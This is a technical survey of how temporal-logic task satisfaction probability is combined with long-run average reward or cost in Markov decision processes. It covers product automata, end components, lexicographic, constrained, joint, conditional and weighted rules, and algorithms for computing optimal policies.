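# Combining temporal-logic satisfaction probability with average reward or cost

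## What is being combined?

In control theory, formal verification and reinforcement learning, an agent that runs forever often has both a task to satisfy and a long-run average reward to maximise or cost to minimise. A temporal-logic formula describes the task as a property of the entire infinite run, such as returning to a charging station again and again or never entering a certain room. The agent receives the reward or incurs the cost at every step. Because its actions have uncertain outcomes, the agent often cannot guarantee that it will satisfy the task and can only make success more or less probable. The combined problem is to choose the agent's behaviour by considering both the probability of satisfying the task and the average reward or cost.

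Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* that the obvious shortcut, folding the task into the reward with a penalty for failure, erases the distinction between what is required and what is merely desirable. In their example, a packet has to travel from one computer to another without interference. On the tapped route, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on. On the leaky route, the hacker steals the packet with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone, so only the leaky route ever meets the requirement. Let R be the recurring cost after a delivery and S the recurring cost after a theft. The average cost is then R on the tapped route and pS + (1 − p)R on the leaky one. A cost-minimizing agent picks the leaky route only if R > S, which means the designer would have to assign a higher cost to a delivered packet than to a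 stolen one. A finer set of states would fix this case by recording whether anybody had read the packet, so that the designer could assign a cost to that. Much of the machinery below does this kind of recording.

### Processes, runs and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) models the agent's surroundings. It has a finite set of states, including one initial state, and a set of available actions in each state. T(x, a)(y) is the probability that action a in state x leads to state y. For temporal logic, a labelling function L gives each state the set of atomic propositions (true-or-false statements) that hold there. A run is an infinite sequence x₀ a₁ x₁ a₂ x₂ … of states and actions in which every step has positive probability. If every state has only one available action, the MDP is a Markov chain.

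Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) set up the model this way in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) use a model without actions in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*. They divide the states into those where the agent chooses the next state and those where it is chosen at random. The two models differ only in representation, because replacing each action with its own random state converts the model with actions into theirs.

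The example throughout is a small MDP with five states, s, w, c, r and d. Its only proposition, also written c, holds in states c and r. The agent starts in s.

| State | Label | Action | Leads to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | none | safe | w | 0 |
| s | none | risky | r with probability 0.9, d with probability 0.1 | 0 |
| w | none | stay | w | 1 |
| w | none | go | c | 0 |
| c | c | return | w | 0 |
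| r | c | loop | r | 10 |
| d | none | loop | d | 0 |

w could represent a work site, c a checkpoint next to it, r a rich site with its own checkpoint, and d a dead end.

A policy, called a strategy in the literature on games, maps the history so far to a probability distribution over the available actions. A deterministic (or pure) policy always puts probability one on a single action, while a randomized policy may spread probability over several. Policies also differ in how much of the past they use. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. A finite-memory policy has a finite set of memory modes, a rule for updating the mode after each step, and a rule that picks the next action from the mode and the current state. "In w, stay twice, then go" is a finite-memory policy because it needs only a counter with three values. An infinite-memory policy might stay once before its first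 trip to c, twice before the second, three times before the third, and so on, which would require an unbounded counter.

Once the policy σ is fixed, every finite history has a definite probability, the product of the choices and the transitions along it:

Pr(x₀ a₁ x₁ … aₙ xₙ) = ∏ σ(x₀ … xᵢ₋₁)(aᵢ) · T(xᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)(xᵢ), for i = 1, …, n.

By a standard extension theorem, these numbers determine a unique probability measure on infinite runs. "The probability that c happens infinitely often" therefore has an exact meaning, even though no finite observation can show whether c does happen infinitely often.

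### The task

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes properties of infinite runs. Its formulas combine atomic propositions using "not", "or" and two temporal operators, X and U. X φ holds at a position if φ holds at the next one. φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every position before that. The common operators F and G are defined from these. F φ ("eventually φ") is short for "true until φ", and G φ ("always φ") is short for "not eventually not φ". For example, G ¬a requires that a never holds, and F a requires that a holds at least once.

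Nesting the two operators gives the properties that matter most for endless operation. GF c means that at every moment c holds now or will hold later, so c holds infinitely often. FG c is stronger and means that c always holds from some moment on. In the example model, a run that loops in r satisfies both formulas, while a run that shuttles between w and c satisfies only GF c. The task in the model is GF c, which sets no limit on the wait between two occurrences of c. An agent in w can therefore wait a thousand steps before going to the checkpoint, then a million the next time, and still succeed, provided it always goes again.

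The satisfaction probability of a policy σ from state x is the measure of the successful runs:

Pr(σ, x, φ) = Pr{ρ : L(ρ) satisfies φ},

where L(ρ) is the sequence of labels along the run ρ. The optimal satisfaction probability is the supremum of this number over all policies. In the model, "safe" followed by any habit of returning to c yields 1, "safe" followed by staying in w for ever yields 0, and "risky" yields 0.9 whatever the agent does afterwards, since neither r nor d leaves it a choice.

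### The average reward

Let rᵢ be the reward of the i-th step of a run ρ. The mean payoff of the run, also called its average reward or gain, is

MP(ρ) = lim inf (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n as n → ∞.

The definition uses the limit inferior because the running average may not converge. Suppose that after "safe" the agent alternates between staying in w, earning 1 per step, and shuttling between w and c, earning nothing, with each phase twice as long as the last. The running average then keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, and its limit inferior is 1/3. For a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, the equally cautious choice is the limit superior.

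Different runs of one policy can have different mean payoffs, so we must also choose how to summarize them. Doyen, Gaba and Guha (2024), in *Expectation in Stochastic Games with Prefix-independent Objectives*, distinguish an expectation view, which gives a single value, from a satisfaction view, which gives pairs (p, λ) such that the payoff is at least λ with probability at least p. Under "risky", the expected mean payoff in the model is 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 0 = 9, although no run earns 9. In the satisfaction view, the payoff is at least 10 with probability 0.9. Below, "average reward" means the expected mean payoff unless stated otherwise.

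Kazemi and colleagues define average reward as the limit inferior of the expected running averages, taking the expectation before the limit. It is always at least the expected mean payoff. The two are equal for every memoryless policy in a finite MDP, because the running averages then converge with probability one.

### From history to state

The reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, but whether an action helps satisfy a temporal task often depends on what happened earlier. Voloshin and colleagues describe a robot that must walk back and forth between an office and a coffee room forever, written GF(office ∧ XF coffee). If a single corridor cell separates the two rooms, the right move there depends on which room the robot visited last. A deterministic policy based only on the current cell always turns the same way and fails. A robot that tosses a coin in the corridor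 visits both rooms infinitely often with probability one, though it makes some wasted trips, so randomization can sometimes replace memory. However, under the rule "once the alarm has sounded, never enter the laboratory", entering the laboratory is harmless before the alarm but violates the task after it. Without a record of the alarm, the current state isn't even enough to determine whether the task has already failed.

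An automaton is a finite machine that tracks progress on the task by changing state as it reads the labels of the run in order. For the robot, three states are enough: "office next", "coffee next" and "round complete". Reading "office" moves the automaton from "office next" to "coffee next", and reading "coffee" then moves it to "round complete", which has the same outgoing transitions as "office next". The robot fulfils its task if and only if the automaton enters "round complete" infinitely often.

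That last clause is an acceptance condition, and the general form used here is the parity condition. Every state x has a number p(x), its priority, and a run ρ is accepting if

min{p(x) : x ∈ Inf(ρ)} is even,

where Inf(ρ) is the set of states that ρ visits infinitely often. With priorities 0 and 1 only, this is a Büchi condition: the states of priority 0 must recur. More priorities express a ranking of good and bad events. Give priority 0 to a completed delivery, 1 to a fault and 2 to everything else, and the accepting runs are those with infinitely many deliveries or only finitely many faults.

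Parity conventions differ between papers. In *Revelations*, a study of partially observable MDPs, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) require the largest recurring priority to be even, while Kazemi and colleagues describe parity automata in which it must be odd. If no priority exceeds 2m, replacing each priority k by 2m − k turns "largest is even" into "smallest is even", and replacing it by 2m + 1 − k turns "largest is odd" into "smallest is even".

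The product MDP runs the process and the automaton side by side:

1. Its states are pairs (x, q) of a process state and an automaton state.
2. It starts in the pair of the initial process state and the automaton state that results from reading that state's label.
3. When action a takes the process from x to y, the automaton reads L(y) and moves from q to its successor q′. The step from (x, q) to (y, q′) therefore has probability T(x, a)(y), and a step to y with any other automaton state has probability zero.
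4. Rewards carry over from the process, and the priority of (x, q) is that of q.

The corridor appears twice in the robot's product, once paired with "office next" and once with "coffee next", so a deterministic memoryless policy can now turn a different way in each. In general, a memoryless policy on the product is a finite-memory policy on the original process, with the automaton as its memory, and it has the same satisfaction probability.

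For GF c in the example model, the construction adds no states. A two-state automaton that records whether the latest label was c gives a product with five reachable states, one for each state of the model, so the priorities can be assigned directly to the model's states, with 0 for c and r and 1 for s, w and d. Kazemi and colleagues let the automaton read the label of the state being left instead of the state being entered. The product then has seven reachable states, because w and r each occur in two versions. The automaton also records each label one step late, but this doesn't change whether an infinite run satisfies GF c.

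The same approach works for rewards that depend on history. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (2010) starts with one automaton for the task and another that assigns the rewards, then reduces the problem to a single MDP with a parity condition and a mean payoff.

### Which automata will do

Step 3 of the construction assumed that the automaton has exactly one successor for each label. LTL translates most easily into nondeterministic Büchi automata, which may have several successors for a label and accept a sequence of labels if at least one way of choosing successors succeeds. In a product with an MDP, the policy has to make these choices as the run unfolds, and the right choice may depend on future events. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the next label is a or b, and before the flip the automaton must branch into a part that allows only a or a part that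 allows only b. Every sequence of labels has a successful branch, so the true satisfaction probability is 1, but no policy in the product can achieve more than 1/2.

Deterministic Büchi automata avoid the guessing, but they can't express some LTL formulas. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2017) works through one such formula, FG a ∨ FG b. Two other kinds of automaton can express these formulas.

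The extra priorities of a deterministic parity automaton let it express every LTL formula, but its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) reports that checking an LTL formula on an MDP is complete for doubly exponential time, so running time of this order is unavoidable in the worst case. Formulas as short as GF c add almost no computation.

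A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton makes nondeterministic choices only in an initial part. All accepting transitions lie in a second, deterministic part that the automaton never leaves. For FG a ∨ FG b, the automaton stays in the initial part until it jumps to a state that checks either "a from now on" or "b from now on". Voloshin and colleagues make the jump an extra action of the agent, with zero cost and no effect on the state of the process. If the agent jumps too early, the run is rejected, but the agent can wait to jump until the process has settled into a region where a will always hold. Not every limit-deterministic automaton preserves the optimal probability in the product. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls those that do "suitable", and Kazemi and colleagues use the broader term "good for MDPs" for any Büchi automaton with this property.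 Letting the agent choose the jump does not work in general against an opponent, so Esparza and colleagues convert limit-deterministic automata into deterministic parity automata before solving games.

### Why the beginning of a run does not count

Put a finite history in front of a run, or cut one off. The set of states that recur for ever stays the same, and so does the parity verdict. The mean payoff does not change either: if the added history has k steps and total reward B, the average after n steps in all is

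B/n + ((n − k)/n) · (average over the other n − k steps),

and as n grows the first term vanishes while the factor (n − k)/n tends to 1. The literature calls this prefix independence, or shift invariance in the terminology of Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*. Many natural objectives lack it. A run that fails to reach a target may succeed once a visit to the target is put in front of it, and a total reward, as Doyen and colleagues define it, shifts by whatever the added history earned.

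Whether a run satisfies an LTL formula can depend on how the run begins. For example, one early occurrence of a violates G ¬a for good. The parity condition on the product is still prefix-independent, because the violation moves the automaton to a rejecting state that it never leaves. The past matters only through the state it has led to. Prefix independence has a drawback for the reward, since an agent may waste a million steps before starting its task without lowering its mean payoff.

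### Where runs end up

Only the infinite tail of a run counts, so what matters about a policy is which states its runs keep visiting. The end components of the MDP describe the possible sets of such states. An end component is a non-empty set of states with at least one chosen action for each state. The chosen actions must never lead out of the set, so an agent that starts inside and takes only these actions stays there forever. They must also make every state in the set reachable from every other.

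Under any policy, however much memory it uses, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability one. Belly and colleagues call this the fundamental theorem of end components and credit it to de Alfaro (1997). Suppose a run takes action a in state x infinitely often, and a leads to y with probability p > 0. The chance of missing y in n successive attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero, so with probability one the run also visits y infinitely often. The actions taken infinitely often therefore lead only to states visited infinitely often. From some moment on, the run takes only these actions and still passes from each of these states to every other, so the set is also connected.

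Conversely, in any end component the agent can visit every state infinitely often with probability one. *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2013) uses a finite-memory strategy for this, but choosing uniformly at random among the component's actions also works.

An end component is accepting if its smallest priority is even. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that the recurring states form an accepting end component. We can therefore search a finite list of end components instead of infinite runs, and the list is short for the example model.

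| States | Actions | Smallest priority | Accepting | Mean payoff when the run uses all the actions for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | stay | 1 | no | 1 |
| w, c | go, return | 0 | yes | 0 |
| w, c | stay, go, return | 0 | yes | from 0 to 1, depending on how often the agent stays |
| r | loop | 0 | yes | 10 |
| d | loop | 1 | no | 0 |

State s belongs to no end component, because no run returns to it. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. The component {w} lies inside {w, c}, so the maximal ones here are {w, c} with all its actions, {r} and {d}. A state lies in at most one maximal end component. An agent in the accepting component {w, c} can still fail, because it can choose to stay in w forever, and its recurring states then form the rejecting component {w}.

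Most of the difficulties in this subject come from the difference shown in the third row of the table. Parity depends only on whether a state recurs, whereas mean payoff depends on how often it recurs. An agent in {w, c} earns more reward by visiting c less often, but it fails the task if it stops visiting c altogether.

The conflict at s is of a different kind. "Safe" always leads to {w, c}, where the agent can satisfy the task with probability one but no policy has a mean payoff above 1. "Risky" gives an expected mean payoff of 9 and a satisfaction probability of 0.9. Neither action is better on both counts, and the model alone does not determine which the agent should take.

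## What can putting satisfaction first mean?

To choose between "safe" and "risky", the agent needs a rule that ranks policies by both satisfaction probability and average reward. Five rules recur in the literature. Let P(σ) be the satisfaction probability of policy σ from the initial state, G(σ) its expected mean payoff, and pₘₐₓ the highest satisfaction probability any policy achieves, which is 1 in the example model. The designer sets the numbers θ, ν and λ.

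| Rule | Objective | How a failed run counts | Action in s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | maximize G(σ) among policies with P(σ) = pₘₐₓ | it lowers P, and its reward enters G | safe |
| Constrained | maximize G(σ) subject to P(σ) ≥ θ | it uses up part of the allowance 1 − θ, and its reward enters G | risky if θ ≤ 0.9, safe if θ = 1 |
| Joint event | maximize the probability that φ holds and MP ≥ ν | as zero, like a successful run with MP below ν | safe if ν ≤ 1, risky if 1 < ν ≤ 10 |
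| Conditional | maximize the expected MP given φ, among policies with P(σ) = pₘₐₓ | it lowers P, and its reward has no effect | safe |
| Weighted sum | maximize G(σ) + λP(σ) | it forfeits λ, and its reward enters G | safe if λ > 80, risky if λ < 80 |

Only the lexicographic and conditional rules give satisfaction absolute priority. Under the constrained rule, satisfaction has priority only until its probability reaches θ, and under the other two, a high enough reward can outweigh a lower probability of satisfaction.

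### Strict priority

*Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) defines the lexicographic rule for any two functions f and g that assign a number to each policy. A policy solves the problem if it attains the supremum of f over all policies and, among the policies that do so, the supremum of g. Here f is P and g is G.

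In the example model, the policies with P = 1 are those that take "safe" and then return to c infinitely often with probability one. If the agent stays in w for n steps between trips to c, it collects n units of reward every n + 2 steps, so its mean payoff is n/(n + 2). This approaches 1 as n grows, and an agent with unbounded memory can reach 1 exactly by making each stay longer than the last. The lexicographic optimum is therefore P = 1 and G = 1. Compared with "risky", this raises the satisfaction probability by 0.1 and lowers the average reward by 8.

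The agent makes this sacrifice however large it is. Suppose that "risky" led to d with a probability of only one in a million. Its satisfaction probability would be 0.999999 and its expected mean payoff 9.99999, but the agent would still choose "safe" and give up almost 9 units per step forever. It would choose "safe" even if the reward at r were a billion.

Reward matters only among policies that tie for the highest satisfaction probability. Such ties are common when pₘₐₓ is 1, because there are usually many ways to complete a task with certainty. When pₘₐₓ is below 1, two routes tie only if they are exactly equally likely to succeed, so the reward mostly affects what the agent does after it reaches an accepting end component.

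A policy with P = 1 can still have failing runs, as long as their total probability is zero. Sure satisfaction excludes those runs too, so it is stricter than any of the five rules.

### A required probability

The constrained rule requires a satisfaction probability of at least θ instead of the highest possible one. In the example model, "risky" meets any θ up to 0.9 and earns 9, the highest expected mean payoff available. At θ = 1 the agent must take "safe", and for values in between the best policies use a biased coin to choose between the two in s. In any model, setting θ = pₘₐₓ gives the lexicographic problem, and a higher θ has no solution. A designer who doesn't know pₘₐₓ must compute it first or risk setting a threshold that no policy can meet.

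*MULTIGAIN 2.0* (Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that solves problems of this form. The user can require, for example, that the agent visit certain states infinitely often with probability at least 0.75, and can bound the share of time the agent spends in given states. The tool then looks for a policy with the highest average reward among those that meet the requirements. In one example, an agent moves around a grid of nine cells, two of which are on fire, and earns a reward of 1 for each step in a burning cell. It must collect a watering can before it enters either fire and spend at least 25% of its time at home.

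The optimal average reward in that example is 0.5, but the computed policy ends in two disconnected cycles. Each run settles in only one of them, so the 0.5 and the 25% are averages over runs and may not hold on every run. This can happen whenever the requirements apply only to expectations. Bals and colleagues therefore offer an option that allows only policies with a single recurrent region, so that all runs behave alike in the long run.

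A constraint also gives the agent no reason to raise the satisfaction probability above θ, and the agent may even earn more by failing on purpose. Suppose an agent at r could abandon the checkpoint for good and earn 20 per step from then on. With θ = 0.5, the best policy takes "risky" and abandons the checkpoint on just enough runs to lower the satisfaction probability from 0.9 to 0.5. Its expected mean payoff is then 0.5 · 10 + 0.4 · 20 = 13, compared with 9 if it never abandons the checkpoint. Under the lexicographic rule, the agent would never accept a lower satisfaction probability in return for a higher payoff.

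### Task and reward as one event

For the joint event, a run succeeds only if it satisfies the task and has a mean payoff of at least ν. The objective is

sup over σ of Pr{ρ : ρ satisfies φ and MP(ρ) ≥ ν}.

Chatterjee and Doyen reduce this problem to reaching certain end components, which they call winning. An end component is winning if its smallest priority is even and an agent that never leaves it can achieve an expected mean payoff of at least ν from some state in it. Inside a winning component, the agent can meet both conditions with probability one. If a component is not winning, the probability is zero that a run visits exactly that component's states infinitely often and meets both conditions. The highest probability of meeting both conditions is therefore the highest probability of reaching a winning component.

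With ν = 5, the only winning component in the example model is {r}. The action "risky" reaches it with probability 0.9 and "safe" never reaches it, so the agent takes "risky". With ν = 0.5, {w, c} is also winning, and the agent takes "safe" because that action then succeeds with probability one.

Unlike G, the joint event is evaluated on each run separately. However, it treats a run that fails the task the same as a run that satisfies it but earns slightly less than ν. Suppose that ν = 5 and "risky" led to r with a probability of only 0.01. The agent would still choose "risky", since "safe" has no chance of earning 5, and the probability of satisfying the task would fall from 1 to 0.01. The agent also gains nothing by exceeding ν, so a rich site that yields 10 is worth no more than one that yields 6. The rule does not put satisfaction first, but it fits a mission that is worthless unless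 it covers its running costs.

### Averages over successful runs only

The conditional rule keeps the strict priority of P but measures reward only on runs that satisfy the task. For a policy with P(σ) > 0, the quantity to maximize is

E[MP | φ] = E[MP · 1(φ)] / P(σ),

where 1(φ) is 1 on runs that satisfy φ and 0 on all others. Voloshin and colleagues use the corresponding average cost, to which they add the cost that the agent incurs before a run settles into its long-run behaviour. In the example model, the conditional average is at most 1 under "safe" and exactly 10 under "risky".

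Conditioning puts satisfaction first only if the agent is also restricted to policies with the highest satisfaction probability. Without that restriction, the agent would take "risky" even if it led to r only once in a million attempts, because the average would exclude the other 999,999.

For tasks such as "never enter a bad state", Busatto-Gaston and colleagues show how to remove the failed runs from the model. Let v(x) be the highest probability of staying safe forever from state x. They keep only the states with v(x) > 0 and the actions that preserve this probability on average, then multiply the probability of each step from x to y by v(y)/v(x). Suppose the example model had no "safe" action and the task was to avoid d. Then v(s) = 0.9, v(r) = 1 and v(d) = 0, so "risky" would lead to r with probability 0.9 · 1/0.9 = 1 and to d with probability 0. The ordinary average reward in the modified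 model is 10, which is the conditional average in the original one.

The conditional and lexicographic rules can lead to different choices when several policies have the same satisfaction probability. For example, two actions might each succeed with probability 0.9. The first gives a reward of 10 per step after success and nothing after failure, while the second gives 9 after success and 20 after failure. The expected average rewards are 9 and 10.1, so the agent takes the second action under the lexicographic rule. Given success, the average rewards are 10 and 9, so it takes the first under the conditional rule.

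The better answer depends on whether the rewards after a failure are real. A vehicle that has missed its destination still burns fuel, and an agent assessed only on successful runs gains nothing by switching off the engine. On the other hand, the 20 units might exist only because the designer forgot to stop the rewards after a failed mission.

In Safe Delivery, the packet example of Voloshin and colleagues, putting satisfaction first means the designer no longer has to make a received packet cost more than a stolen one (R > S). The tapped route is ruled out because its satisfaction probability is 0. The leaky route has satisfaction probability 1 − p and a conditional average cost of R. Since S no longer appears, the designer can assign theft a realistic, high cost without affecting the choice of route.

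The agent would make the same choice even if p were 0.999 and the hacker stole almost every packet. An owner who would rather have a packet read than stolen has therefore specified the wrong task, and no value of S can fix that.

### A price on failure

The weighted sum G(σ) + λP(σ) adds a bonus of λ for satisfaction, in the same units as the average reward. In the example model, "safe" scores 1 + λ and "risky" scores 9 + 0.9λ, so the weighted sum ranks "safe" higher, as the lexicographic rule does, only if λ exceeds 80.

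The threshold changes with the model. If "risky" fails with probability ε, its value is (1 − ε)(10 + λ), and "safe" is better if

λ > 9/ε − 10.

This gives a threshold of 80 for ε = 0.1 and 8,999,990 for a risk of one in a million. The threshold also depends on the rewards after a failure. If d gave a reward of x per step instead of 0, with ε = 0.1, "risky" would be worth 9 + 0.1x + 0.9λ and the threshold would be 80 + x. A designer could therefore set x = −80, and any positive λ would then favour "safe". In this model, a penalty in the failure state can have the same effect as a weight on satisfaction.

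That is not always possible. In Safe Delivery, a realistic cost on each outcome favours the tapped route, but a separate weight λ on satisfaction can correct this. The leaky route then has the higher weighted value if λ(1 − p) > p(S − R). If a theft costs 100 more than a delivery and happens one time in ten, any λ above about 11.1 is enough. The example therefore counts against costs that leave out part of the task, not against every weighted sum.

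In a known finite model, a large enough weight always exists. The agent has finitely many deterministic ways to reach end components and finitely many end components to settle in, and each of these has a best mean payoff. Together they give a finite list of plans. More complicated policies can mix these plans, but they can't achieve a higher weighted sum than the best plan on the list. Let the lexicographic optimum have mean payoff g₀, and consider a plan with satisfaction probability q < pₘₐₓ and mean payoff g. The lexicographic optimum has the higher weighted sum if

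λ > (g − g₀)/(pₘₐₓ − q).

The threshold is the largest of these fractions. In the example model, "risky" gives (9 − 1)/(1 − 0.9) = 80, and "safe" followed by staying in w for ever gives (1 − 1)/(1 − 0) = 0. Dividing the range of the rewards by the smallest gap in probability gives a cruder bound, here 10/0.1 = 100.

The argument works only if the list is finite. Suppose the agent could choose among infinitely many risky actions with failure probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each giving a reward of 10 per step after success. The threshold 9/ε − 10 would have no upper bound, so no single weight would make "safe" the best choice.

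Even in a finite model, a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't calculate the threshold. Kazemi and colleagues face this problem when they turn a task into a reward for a learning agent. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition of the automaton and a penalty each time it restarts the automaton. They prove that any penalty larger than 1/pₘᵢₙ makes the agent maximize the satisfaction probability. The value pₘᵢₙ is a lower bound on the long-run frequency of restarts across all deterministic memoryless policies on the product that keep restarting. If that bound were 0.01, any penalty above 100 would be enough.

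When Kazemi and colleagues add an external average reward, the agent mostly collects that reward, but at each step, with probability β, it has to show that it can still reach an accepting transition. A smaller β lets the agent come closer to the optimal average reward, but the penalty needed in their proof grows roughly in proportion to 1/β. In their experiments, they tuned the parameters by hand, with penalties between 1 and 150. Their theorems guarantee that suitable penalties exist, but computing them from the formulas would require knowledge of the environment that the learning agent lacks.

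### Arguments for and against strict priority

Voloshin and colleagues argue that strict priority keeps the task separate from the cost. The formula specifies the task, and the cost only ranks the policies most likely to satisfy it. The cost can therefore be a plain quantity such as time or energy, with no bonuses for progress on the task. They warn that agents trained on such hand-made bonuses have exploited them in unanticipated ways, sometimes with catastrophic results.

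Strict priority also means the designer doesn't have to decide how many kilowatt-hours a given reduction in collision probability is worth. Multiplying every reward in the example model by 1,000 leaves the lexicographic choice unchanged but raises the weight needed for "safe" from 80 to 80,000.

The main objection to putting satisfaction first is that it can worsen the second objective without limit. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues illustrate this with Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes in the ice. Their robot first maximizes its probability of reaching a target and then minimizes the expected number of steps on successful runs. The second criterion differs from average reward, but the order of priority is the same. In one grid, the shortest path has 10 steps. At one point on it, the robot could slip into a hole if it stepped right, so it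 repeatedly steps up and comes back until it ends up on the right without having risked the hole. It needs 33.85 steps on average. In another grid, the shortest path also has 10 steps, but the best policy under strict priority needs 264.04 on average and still reaches the target with a probability of only 0.68. Because the shortest paths ignore slipping, these gaps are only a rough measure of how many steps the strict priority adds.

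The same experiments show that maximizing probability alone is worse. For the first grid, the model checker Storm returned a policy that was equally likely to reach the target but needed 345.34 steps on average. Across 100 random layouts, Storm's policies took at least twice as long as those of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues in nine out of ten layouts, and at least ten times as long in 69%. A second criterion is clearly worth having, but there is dispute over whether it should ever outweigh satisfaction probability.

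Another objection is that strict priority makes the agent's behaviour depend on differences too small to measure. Distinguishing a one-in-a-million risk from no risk takes on the order of a million trials. In the version of the example model where "risky" fails once in a million attempts, if "safe" turned out to fail twice in a million, the lexicographic rule would make the agent switch to "risky", and its average reward would jump from about 1 to about 10.

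A constraint with a small tolerance, such as θ = pₘₐₓ − 0.00001, avoids much of this. It lets the agent take "risky" when the risk is one in a million. In the original model, where the risk is one in ten, the agent could take "risky" on at most one run in 10,000 and would gain less than 0.001 in average reward. The designer still has to choose the tolerance, but it is a probability of failure, which people can judge without knowing the rewards.

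These objections matter less when the agent can recover from its mistakes. Kazemi and colleagues consider MDPs in which the agent can reach every state from every other, together with tasks that remain achievable whatever has happened so far. They prove that the highest satisfaction probability in this setting is either 0 or 1, so the agent never has to give up reward for a slightly better chance of avoiding a dead end. Strict priority can still lower the average reward substantially, because a task such as FG c forces the agent to give up any rewards that it can earn only by leaving c again and again. A task such as GF c doesn't lower the average reward if some state has the label c and the agent has unbounded memory, because the agent can visit c more and more rarely and still earn as much as it would without the task.

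## How is a satisfaction-first policy computed?

When the designer knows every transition probability, a few graph algorithms and linear programs can compute an optimal policy under either the joint-event or the lexicographic rule. For both rules, the computation finds the accepting end components of the product MDP, calculates the best mean payoff in each, and then plans the route from the initial state to the components worth reaching. Only the planning step differs between the two rules.

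### Finding the accepting end components

An MDP with n states can have almost 2ⁿ end components, so an algorithm can't check them one by one. Chatterjee and Doyen look only for the largest accepting ones. They go through the even priorities 2i = 0, 2, 4 and so on, and for each of them:

1. delete every state whose priority is smaller than 2i, then every action that could lead to a deleted state and every state that has no actions left, until nothing changes;
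2. split the remaining states into maximal end components;
3. keep the components that contain a state of priority 2i.

The split in step 2 starts from strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of states with a path from each state to every other. An action that might lead out of its strongly connected component can't belong to any end component, so the algorithm deletes it. It then deletes states with no actions left and looks for strongly connected components again. Each repetition deletes at least one action, so the process soon ends.

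Every accepting end component lies inside one that this search finds. If the smallest priority in an end component U is 2i, step 1 leaves U intact, so U lies inside one of the maximal components from step 2. That larger component contains a state of priority 2i and none of smaller priority, so it is also accepting. When components kept for different priorities overlap, the one with the smaller priority contains the other, because the union of two overlapping end components is an end component.

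The algorithm has to delete states before it splits the model into maximal end components. Consider a second small model, in which a machine can run in a slow mode, earning 3 per step, or in a fast mode, earning 8. To change modes it has to pass through a repair state, where it can also wait and collect 20 per step from an insurer. Changing modes earns nothing. The task is to visit repair only finitely often, so "slow" and "fast" have priority 2 and "repair" has priority 1. The three states form a single maximal end component whose smallest priority is odd, even though the machine can succeed by staying in one mode. For priority 2, the algorithm first deletes "repair" and then finds the accepting components {slow} and {fast}.

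In the example model, step 1 of the search for priority 0 deletes nothing. Step 2 removes s because both of its actions lead out of its strongly connected component. Three maximal end components remain, and the algorithm keeps two of them, {w, c} and {r}.

### The best mean payoff in a component

Let μ(x, a) be the long-run share of steps in which the agent is in state x and takes action a, and let rew(x, a) be the reward for that step. A linear program over these shares gives the highest mean payoff in a component U:

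maximize Σ μ(x, a) · rew(x, a)

subject to Σ μ(x, a) = 1, μ(x, a) ≥ 0, and, for every state y in U,

Σₐ μ(y, a) = Σ μ(x, a) · T(x, a)(y).

The last equation balances the flow, since in the long run the agent must leave y as often as it enters y. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* uses this kind of program for models in which the agent's states alternate with random states.

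In {w, c}, the balance equations make the shares of "go" and "return" equal, and only "stay" earns a reward. The optimum is therefore 1, reached when "stay" has the whole share. In {r}, the optimum is 10.

The solution for {w, c} describes an agent that stays in w forever and fails the task, because the program does not include the priorities. The number 1 is still the best mean payoff of an agent that satisfies the task, by a lemma on which the rest of the method depends.

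### Why parity does not lower the mean payoff

Let U be an end component whose smallest priority is even, and let v\* be the highest expected mean payoff that an agent can achieve without leaving U. Chatterjee and Doyen's lemma implies that some policy satisfies the parity condition and has a mean payoff of at least v\*, both with probability one, from every state of U.

The proof combines two deterministic memoryless policies. The payoff policy maximizes the expected mean payoff in U. The visiting policy reaches a state of the smallest priority with probability one from anywhere in U.

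The value v\* is the same for every starting state in U because the agent can get from any state of U to any other with probability one without lowering its mean payoff. Under the payoff policy, each run ends up in a recurrent set of states, and every such set has an average of exactly v\*. A higher average would contradict the definition of v\*, and a lower one would make the policy suboptimal from the states in that set. The running average therefore tends to v\* on almost every run, not only in expectation. So for every ε > 0 there is a number j(ε) such that after any ℓ ≥ j(ε) steps of the payoff policy, the average is at least v\* − ε with probability at least 1 − ε.

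The combined policy proceeds in rounds. In round i, the agent

1. follows the visiting policy until it reaches a state of the smallest priority, which takes kᵢ steps;
2. follows the payoff policy for ℓᵢ steps, where ℓᵢ is at least j(1/i) and at least i · kᵢ · W, and W is the largest absolute value of any reward.

Even if the agent receives the worst possible reward, −W, at every step of the visiting phase, the average over round i is, with probability at least 1 − 1/i, no lower than

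(ℓᵢ(v\* − 1/i) − kᵢW) / (kᵢ + ℓᵢ) ≥ v\* − 1/i − 2kᵢW/ℓᵢ ≥ v\* − 3/i.

The shortfall 3/i tends to zero as the rounds go on. Each round also visits the smallest priority in U, which is even. The agent never leaves U, so this is the smallest priority that recurs.

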